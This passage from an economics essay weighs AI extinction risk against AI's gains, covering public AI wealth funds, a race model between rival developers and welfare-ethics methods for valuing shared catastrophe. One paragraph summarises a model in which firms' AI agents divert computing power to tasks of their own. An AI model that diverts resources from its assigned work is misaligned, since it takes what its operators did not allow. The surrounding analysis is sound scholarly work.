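Politicians have started to propose schemes of this kind. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a June 2026 press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, describes a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The shares would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion at the time. Paying out 5 percent of the fund annually would give each American more than $1,000 a year.

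A thousand dollars is 2.5 percent of average consumption. Someone whose only gain from AI was that payment should accept an extinction risk of up to about 0.4 percent, whether γ is 1 or 2. That cutoff is close to the 0.38 percent that superforecasters gave for extinction from AI, and far below Metaculus users' estimate. If the fund grew tenfold, the payment would be $10,000 and the cutoff at γ = 2 would be 3.2 percent.

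The bill would also give the public some say over the risk. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could try to block decisions it thought harmful. That influence could matter more than the money if owners and workers disagree about how much risk to take.

Smaller stakes have supporters too. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers talks about a stake in one company. President Trump spoke warmly of making the public partners in AI firms, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026), the British member of parliament Liam Byrne presents his proposed National AI Dividend Fund as a way to help build the machines and share the wealth. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc,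 2026) reports a survey in which 69 percent supported making AI companies hand half of their stock to a public fund.

In the ten-person economy, dividing just 5 percent of the whole gain equally would give each person $18,000 a year, and a worker would then accept a 4.9 percent risk. With 50 percent, a worker would accept 12.0 percent. The actual proposals fall well short of giving everyone a stake in the whole gain, because they cover only particular companies and a single country. A government that holds shares also has a conflict of interest, since it profits from the firms whose safety it regulates.

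Extinction would affect every country, but taxes and dividends stop at national borders. Growiec and colleagues point out that people in a country without its own AI companies are in the same position as people whose AI systems keep the proceeds, since in both cases the income goes elsewhere. AI might even take income away from poorer countries. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises two papers by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. Their 2019 paper shows that the effect of worker-replacing AI on wages and inequality depends on how governments respond. In their 2021 paper, they warn that AI may undo development strategies that rely on cheap labour and so widen the gap between countries.

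Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population. Suppose everybody in the world started with the same consumption, and AI gave Americans unlimited wealth, shared it perfectly among them and gave everyone else nothing. At γ = 2, a planner who counted the whole world would accept an extinction risk of less than 0.7 percent.

### When investors and rivals decide

Private investors and competing developers, rather than a planner or a vote of workers, decide whether to build AI. Each may ignore some of the risk.

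*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models firms whose AI agents divert computing power from useful work to tasks of their own. The more they divert, the more likely it is that everyone loses part of their income at once. Each investor allows for this danger when valuing a project but treats its probability as fixed, because one firm's capacity hardly changes it. In the basic version, investors can therefore build too much AI, in which case a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. But in an example with two industries, investors build too little in one of them, because expanding it raises prices in the other and draws that industry's AI agents back to useful work. The model can't show how much extinction risk workers or owners would accept, because the loss is partial and takes the same fraction of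 both groups' incomes.

Extinction enters directly in Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two rivals race to deploy an artificial general intelligence worth V to the winner. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π. If it fails, both rivals suffer a loss D. When the loser of the race gets nothing, the payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

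The loss appears in both lines, so it drops out when a rival compares leading with following. Each rival prefers to lead whenever πV exceeds I, however bad the catastrophe. The catastrophe cancels in Tan's model because the rivals share it whoever causes it, while population cancels in Jones's because everyone shares both the gain and the loss.

If I = 1, π is 90 percent and D = 100, a rival will deploy once V is above 1.1. But the leader gains on average only when V is above 12.2, and the two together gain only when it is above 23.3. If V is 5, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower 10, so each would rather lead. Tan calls the range in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as D increases. If each rival thinks its own chance of success is 90 percent and the other's is 85 percent, each would deploy even an AI with no commercial value to stop the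 other from going first.

All this assumes that if one rival holds back, the other deploys anyway with the same chance of disaster. If holding back might persuade the other to wait, D matters again. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the stage before the race begins, in which rivals can cooperate if the loss from disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan's social planner counts only the two rivals' losses, so it is less cautious than one that included the public's. If ten people each stood to lose 100, V would have to be above 112.

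Tan suggests two remedies. The first is to make the leader deposit money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate. The money has to be deposited in advance because nobody would be left to pay a penalty after extinction. For the leader to make the same choice as Tan's planner, the deposit would have to be 2D, which Tan concedes is more than any company or state could raise, though a smaller one would still delay deployment. The second remedy is for the winner of the race to share the prize with the loser. In the example above, the loser would have to receive about 48 percent of the prize.

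Transfers to workers wouldn't slow the race in the same way. If a tax took half of the winner's prize and gave it to the public, rivals would deploy once V passed 2.2 instead of 1.1, still far below 23.3. The tax would have to take about 95 percent to raise the threshold to 23.3. A payment large enough for workers to accept a risk could therefore leave developers nearly as eager as before to take a bigger one.

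## How should a death shared by all be weighed against gains shared by few?

Taxes and dividends can spread AI's gains more evenly, but extinction would affect everyone equally with or without them. A planner who dislikes inequality would value gains less if they went to only one person in ten. It is less clear whether that planner should consider everyone dying together better or worse than the same number of separate deaths.

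Suppose the ten-person economy before AI, when everyone has a utility of 6, faces one of two risks. In the *common gamble*, there is a 10 percent chance that all ten people die. In the *certain loss*, exactly one person dies, chosen by a fair lottery. Both cases have one expected death, and both give each person a 10 percent chance of dying. Jones's reason for treating the two cases alike is that each person's risk is the same.

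### Prospects beforehand and lives afterwards

A planner who judges *ex ante* looks at each person's prospects before anyone knows what will happen, and by this standard the two cases are identical. A planner who judges *ex post* looks at how everyone's life turns out in each possible outcome, then averages over the outcomes. The common gamble leaves all ten people in the same condition, alive or dead, while the certain loss leaves nine alive and one dead.

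The distinction makes no difference to a planner who adds up utilities. If ten people each have an expected utility of 5.4, the expected total is 54 in either case. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up utilities. He proved that if individuals and the planner all rank gambles by expected utility, and the planner prefers one gamble to another whenever every individual does (the *Pareto principle*), then the planner must be maximising a weighted sum of individual utilities. If people also count equally, the weights are equal.

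A planner who wants to give more weight to the worse off must give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, finds a serious fault in each of the usual ways of doing this.

An ex ante planner can approve of a gamble that is sure to end badly. Suppose climate change will either help people near the poles and hurt those near the equator, or do the reverse, and that both outcomes are much worse than no climate change. If each person's chance of gaining makes up for their chance of losing, this planner sees no harm in climate change.

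An ex post planner can reject a gamble that everyone wants to take. Suppose AI would raise each of the ten people's consumption tenfold but carry a 10 percent risk of extinction. At γ = 2 each person's expected utility rises from 6 to 6.21, so all ten want to go ahead. A planner who gives priority to the worse off by adding up the square roots of utilities refuses, because the expected value per person falls from √6, or 2.45, to 0.9 × √6.9, or 2.36. Nobody is worse off than anybody else in either outcome, so a concern for equality can hardly explain the refusal.

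### Keeney's result

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney studied planners who want to spread risk evenly. If one person faces a 20 percent risk of death and another faces none, there is an 80 percent chance that nobody dies and a 20 percent chance that one person does. If each instead faces an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that nobody dies rises to 81 percent, the chance of one death falls to 18 percent, and there is a 1 percent chance that both die. Spreading the risk keeps expected deaths the same but raises both the chance that nobody dies and the chance that both people do.

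In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Keeney showed that if a planner's preferences depend only on the number of deaths, a planner who always favours the more even spread of risk must prefer a small chance of many deaths to the certainty of a few, and so must prefer the common gamble to the certain loss. In the ten-person economy, the chance that everybody lives is zero under the certain loss, 35 percent under ten independent 10 percent risks, and 90 percent under the common gamble. Keeney concluded that fairness in spreading risk conflicts with a special aversion to catastrophes.

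Applying this to AI is questionable because it assumes that one person's death is independent of another's, whereas in an extinction everyone dies together. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) point out in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* that the link can disappear without independence. An ex ante planner who gives priority to people with poor prospects is neutral between the common gamble and the certain loss, because everyone's prospects are the same in both. So a wish to spread risk evenly commits a planner to favouring common catastrophes only if the planner considers only the number of deaths.

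### Equality in how lives turn out

Fleurbaey proposes a different method, which does favour them. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the equally distributed equivalent, measured in utility instead of consumption, and then averages these levels, weighted by probability. If priority takes the form of square roots, the equivalent is the square of the average root:

common gamble: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4

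certain loss: (0.9 × √6)² = 4.86

The common gamble is better. This planner would accept up to a 19 percent chance of extinction to avoid the certain death of one person in ten.

Fleurbaey's method sometimes goes against what individuals would choose, which he defends with an example. Ann and Bob can each have a utility of 2 for certain, or a coin toss can give one of them 4 and the other nothing. Each of them, thinking only of themselves, is indifferent. But one of them is sure to lose from the toss, and would object on learning who. The planner has little reason to defer to their indifference, because it depends on not knowing who will lose. When everyone gains or loses together, it is no longer certain that someone will lose, and Fleurbaey's planner follows the individuals' preferences.

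Bovens (2014) argues in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects* that a planner may reasonably care about several kinds of inequality at once. In his examples, two people each end up with a utility of 1 or 0.

| | Equal outcomes? | Each person's fate certain? | Group's total certain? | Equal prospects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared fate:** a coin toss gives both people 1 or both 0 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
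| **Fair lottery:** a coin toss gives one person 1 and the other 0 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Favoured person:** one person gets 1 for certain | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A risk of extinction is a shared fate, so someone who minds only unequal outcomes prefers it to the other two cases, while someone who minds only uncertainty about the group's total ranks it last. Bovens lets the planner give each concern any weight. His method therefore explains why people who all care about the badly off can disagree about extinction, but it doesn't settle the disagreement.

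In *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012) find more ways to satisfy ex ante and ex post aims together when each person simply lives or dies than in general. The gamble on AI is harder to evaluate because the survivors may have very different lives.

### Is extinction worse than the sum of its deaths?

Many people would reject Fleurbaey's ranking and say that a 10 percent chance of losing everybody is much worse than the certain loss of a tenth of the population. Fleurbaey thinks this view attracts people only because a catastrophe for one generation threatens the existence of later ones. If the planner has already counted those later people, Fleurbaey sees no reason to give the catastrophe itself extra weight.

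Jones's growth model counts future people, yet his planner still treats a 10 percent chance of extinction the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population. Births in the model are proportional to population, so killing a tenth of people today also removes a tenth of the people who would have been born later, the same expected loss as from the extinction risk.

Suppose instead that the survivors had as many children in total as the whole population would have had. With birth and death rates both at 1 percent a year and Jones's discounting, the remaining life of someone alive today is worth 33 years at full value, and the whole future is worth 50 years per person alive today. The death of a tenth of people is then as bad as a 6.7 percent chance of extinction, so a 10 percent chance of extinction is one and a half times as bad as the certain loss of a tenth. At the lower discount rate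 Jones also tries, it is nearly three times as bad. Much of the intuition that extinction is special can therefore come from counting future people and expecting a population to recover from any smaller loss.

One could also think the end of humanity is bad beyond any loss to individuals, because it would end every language, science and shared project. Adler and colleagues represent this kind of attitude with a planner who adds up everyone's utility and then takes a concave function of the total, such as its square root, which makes the planner averse to catastrophes. The table shows what chance of extinction this planner and the others would each find as bad as the death of one person in ten.

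| How the planner counts | Victim drawn by lot | Victim known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up utilities | 10% | 10% |
| Square roots of utility, ex ante | 10% | 19% |
| Square roots of utility, ex post | 10% | 10% |
| Fleurbaey's method, with square roots | 19% | 19% |
| Square root of total utility | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Surveys don't clearly show which row most people would choose. *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982) asked people to choose between the certain loss of one unidentified life and independent risks to everybody, and a majority preferred the certain loss. Adler and colleagues cite three later studies in which the public did not support spending more per life to prevent large accidents. Two dealt with transport safety, and preferences about railway accidents may be weak evidence of preferences about extinction.

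### Priority for the worse off in the ten-person economy

These methods can now be applied to AI's gains. If all ten people share a tenfold rise in consumption, each has a utility of 6.9 at γ = 2. If one person takes the whole gain, that person has 6.989 and the rest stay at 6. Write S for the average of the square roots of utility after a successful launch, which is 2.627 when everyone shares and 2.469 when one person wins. The planner breaks even when

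ex post: (1 − δ) × S = √6

ex ante: √(1 − δ) × S = √6

The only difference is whether the planner takes the root before or after allowing for the risk.

| How the planner counts | Everyone shares | One winner | First cutoff divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up utilities | 13.0% | 1.62% | 8.0 |
| Square roots of utility, ex post | 6.7% | 0.79% | 8.6 |
| Square roots of utility, ex ante | 13.0% | 1.57% | 8.3 |
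| Fleurbaey's method, with square roots | 13.0% | 1.57% | 8.3 |
| Square root of total utility | 6.7% | 0.81% | 8.3 |

Giving priority to the worse off reduces both cutoffs by half when judged ex post but barely changes them when judged ex ante. Fleurbaey's method matches the ex ante figures because everyone dies together if the launch fails.

The ex post planner is more cautious because the square root bends every individual's utility function, even when there is nobody to compare that individual with. With √u in place of u, the value of a life-year is

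√u / [u′/(2√u) × c] = 2u/(u′ × c) = 2v(c)

A year of life that was worth six years of consumption is now worth twelve, and doubling the value of life roughly halves the acceptable risk. The last row of the table supports this reading, because the planner there is indifferent to how utility is distributed and still arrives at almost the same cutoffs as the ex post planner.

Priority also adds little to the penalty for concentrated gains, shown as the ratio in the last column. With a ceiling on utility, the winner is only about a sixth better off than the others, so square roots give an extra unit of the winner's utility just 7 percent less weight. Most of the penalty exists without priority, because a very rich person gets so little from more money. Fourth roots halve the ex post cutoffs again, to 3.4 and 0.39 percent, but raise the ratio only to 8.9. Under log utility, where the winner is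 much better off, square roots raise the ex post ratio from 4.0 to 4.8 and still lower the shared-gain cutoff by nearly half, from 27.7 to 15.0 percent.

Bovens defends the extra caution by arguing that a good person finds it harder to get over losing a gamble made on someone else's behalf than one made for themselves. A planner may therefore refuse a risk that everyone affected would accept, though Bovens says they are not obliged to. This argument fits ordinary policy better than extinction, because extinction would leave no planner to feel regret and nobody to blame the planner.

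Fleurbaey's method avoids overruling people who all agree, but its answer depends on people whom the choice can't affect. If the planner also counts ten people who lived on $10,000 a year and have since died, the shared-gain cutoff falls from 13.0 to 9.5 percent. Fleurbaey replies that it is reasonable to worry about later generations ending up worse off than earlier ones, as advocates of sustainability do. The planner could leave the dead out, but might then judge the same policy differently at a different date. Fleurbaey still calls the problem a serious challenge, since he also proves that a planner who avoids it must go back to a weighted sum of utilities.

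### Where zero sits

All the cutoffs that use roots depend on death having a utility of exactly zero. The choice of zero doesn't matter to a planner who adds up utilities, but it does to one who takes their square roots first. Adding 5 to utilities of 1 and 2 leaves the difference between them unchanged, but √7 − √6 is smaller than √2 − √1.

Under Jones's formula with γ = 2, someone living on $5,000 a year has a utility of −1, which has no real square root. To include that person, the planner has to move zero down by at least one unit. A one-unit shift gives death a score of 1 and an average life a score of 7, and it raises the ex post cutoffs from 6.7 to 9.1 percent for shared gains and from 0.79 to 1.1 percent for a single winner. Moving zero further down brings the cutoffs closer to those of a planner who adds up utilities. Bovens puts zero at the worst outcome anyone might expect in the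 kind of choice at hand, so the same life could get a different score in a different choice.

The choice of zero matters even more when the planner gives stronger priority to the worse off. If the planner uses logarithms instead of square roots and sets death at zero, death scores minus infinity, so an ex post planner refuses any risk of extinction, whatever the gain. Adler and colleagues therefore exclude such functions from ex post use. An ex ante planner can use the logarithm because everyone still has some chance of living, and the one-winner cutoff is then 1.5 percent.

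The choice of function also affects whose death counts most. A planner who adds up utilities gives a small cut in the risk of death 1.27 times as much weight for a person who consumes $60,000 a year, with a utility of 6.33, as for one who consumes $20,000, with a utility of 5. Dollar values gave a ratio of about eleven to one. Adding up the square roots of utilities reduces the ratio to 1.13, ex ante or ex post, and adding up logarithms ex ante makes the two equal. An ex ante planner who gives the worse off still more priority counts the poorer life for more. But Adler and colleagues show that an ex post planner who sets death at zero always counts the richer life for more, since that person loses more by dying.

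### Imposing a risk on people who gain nothing

None of these methods takes into account whether the people at risk have agreed to it. Keeney's *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, another paper from 1980, describes projects such as power plants, where a small group often bears the risk and a different group benefits. With AI, the risk would fall on everyone and the benefit perhaps on a few. Keeney and Winkler's *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) separates the fairness of the process that leads to deaths from the fairness of the deaths themselves. Judged by deaths alone, a risk of extinction looks fair on both counts, because everyone faces the same chance and would meet the same end. It looks unfair only when the planner also considers who gains.

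In the one-winner economy, a planner who adds up utilities accepts a 1.6 percent risk of extinction. For each of the nine people who gain nothing, this is as bad as losing about $3,500 a year for life. Few people would approve taxing nine workers that much to make a tenth very rich, and the risk is harder to justify because, unlike a tax, it can't be refunded.

The strictest view is that nobody may expose others to a risk of death for a gain those others won't share. The cutoff for the one-winner economy is then zero, as it is for a planner who cares only about the worst off. Echenique and colleagues accept inequality when survival requires it, but not in times of abundance. Their reasoning doesn't support the one-winner AI, which risks survival for an unequal gain.

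A ban on all imposed risks would stop ordinary life, since every lorry and power station endangers people who never agreed to it. These everyday risks can be justified because they are usually small and mutual. People endure the dangers that others create and benefit from creating some themselves, so most come out ahead over a lifetime. That justification does not apply to a single large gamble whose benefits go to a few.

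Refusing AI can also impose harm on others. If AI would cure a fatal disease, healthy people who block it leave the patients to die. Bostrom's argument that the worst off should want an early launch is persuasive in this case, but only for patients who would get the cure. Children and people not yet born can't consent to either launching AI or refusing it.

Requiring a majority instead of unanimity, as Häggström suggests, would block the one-winner AI but not every unfair one. Suppose six of the ten people share the whole gain, so that each consumes 16 times as much as before and the other four gain nothing. At γ = 2, each of the six would vote for an extinction risk of up to 13.5 percent, while a planner who adds up all ten utilities would accept at most 8.6 percent. The vote could therefore impose more risk on the four than the planner would. Each of the four would need about $51,000 more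 a year to accept even 8.6 percent. The six could pay that and still consume 15 times what they started with.
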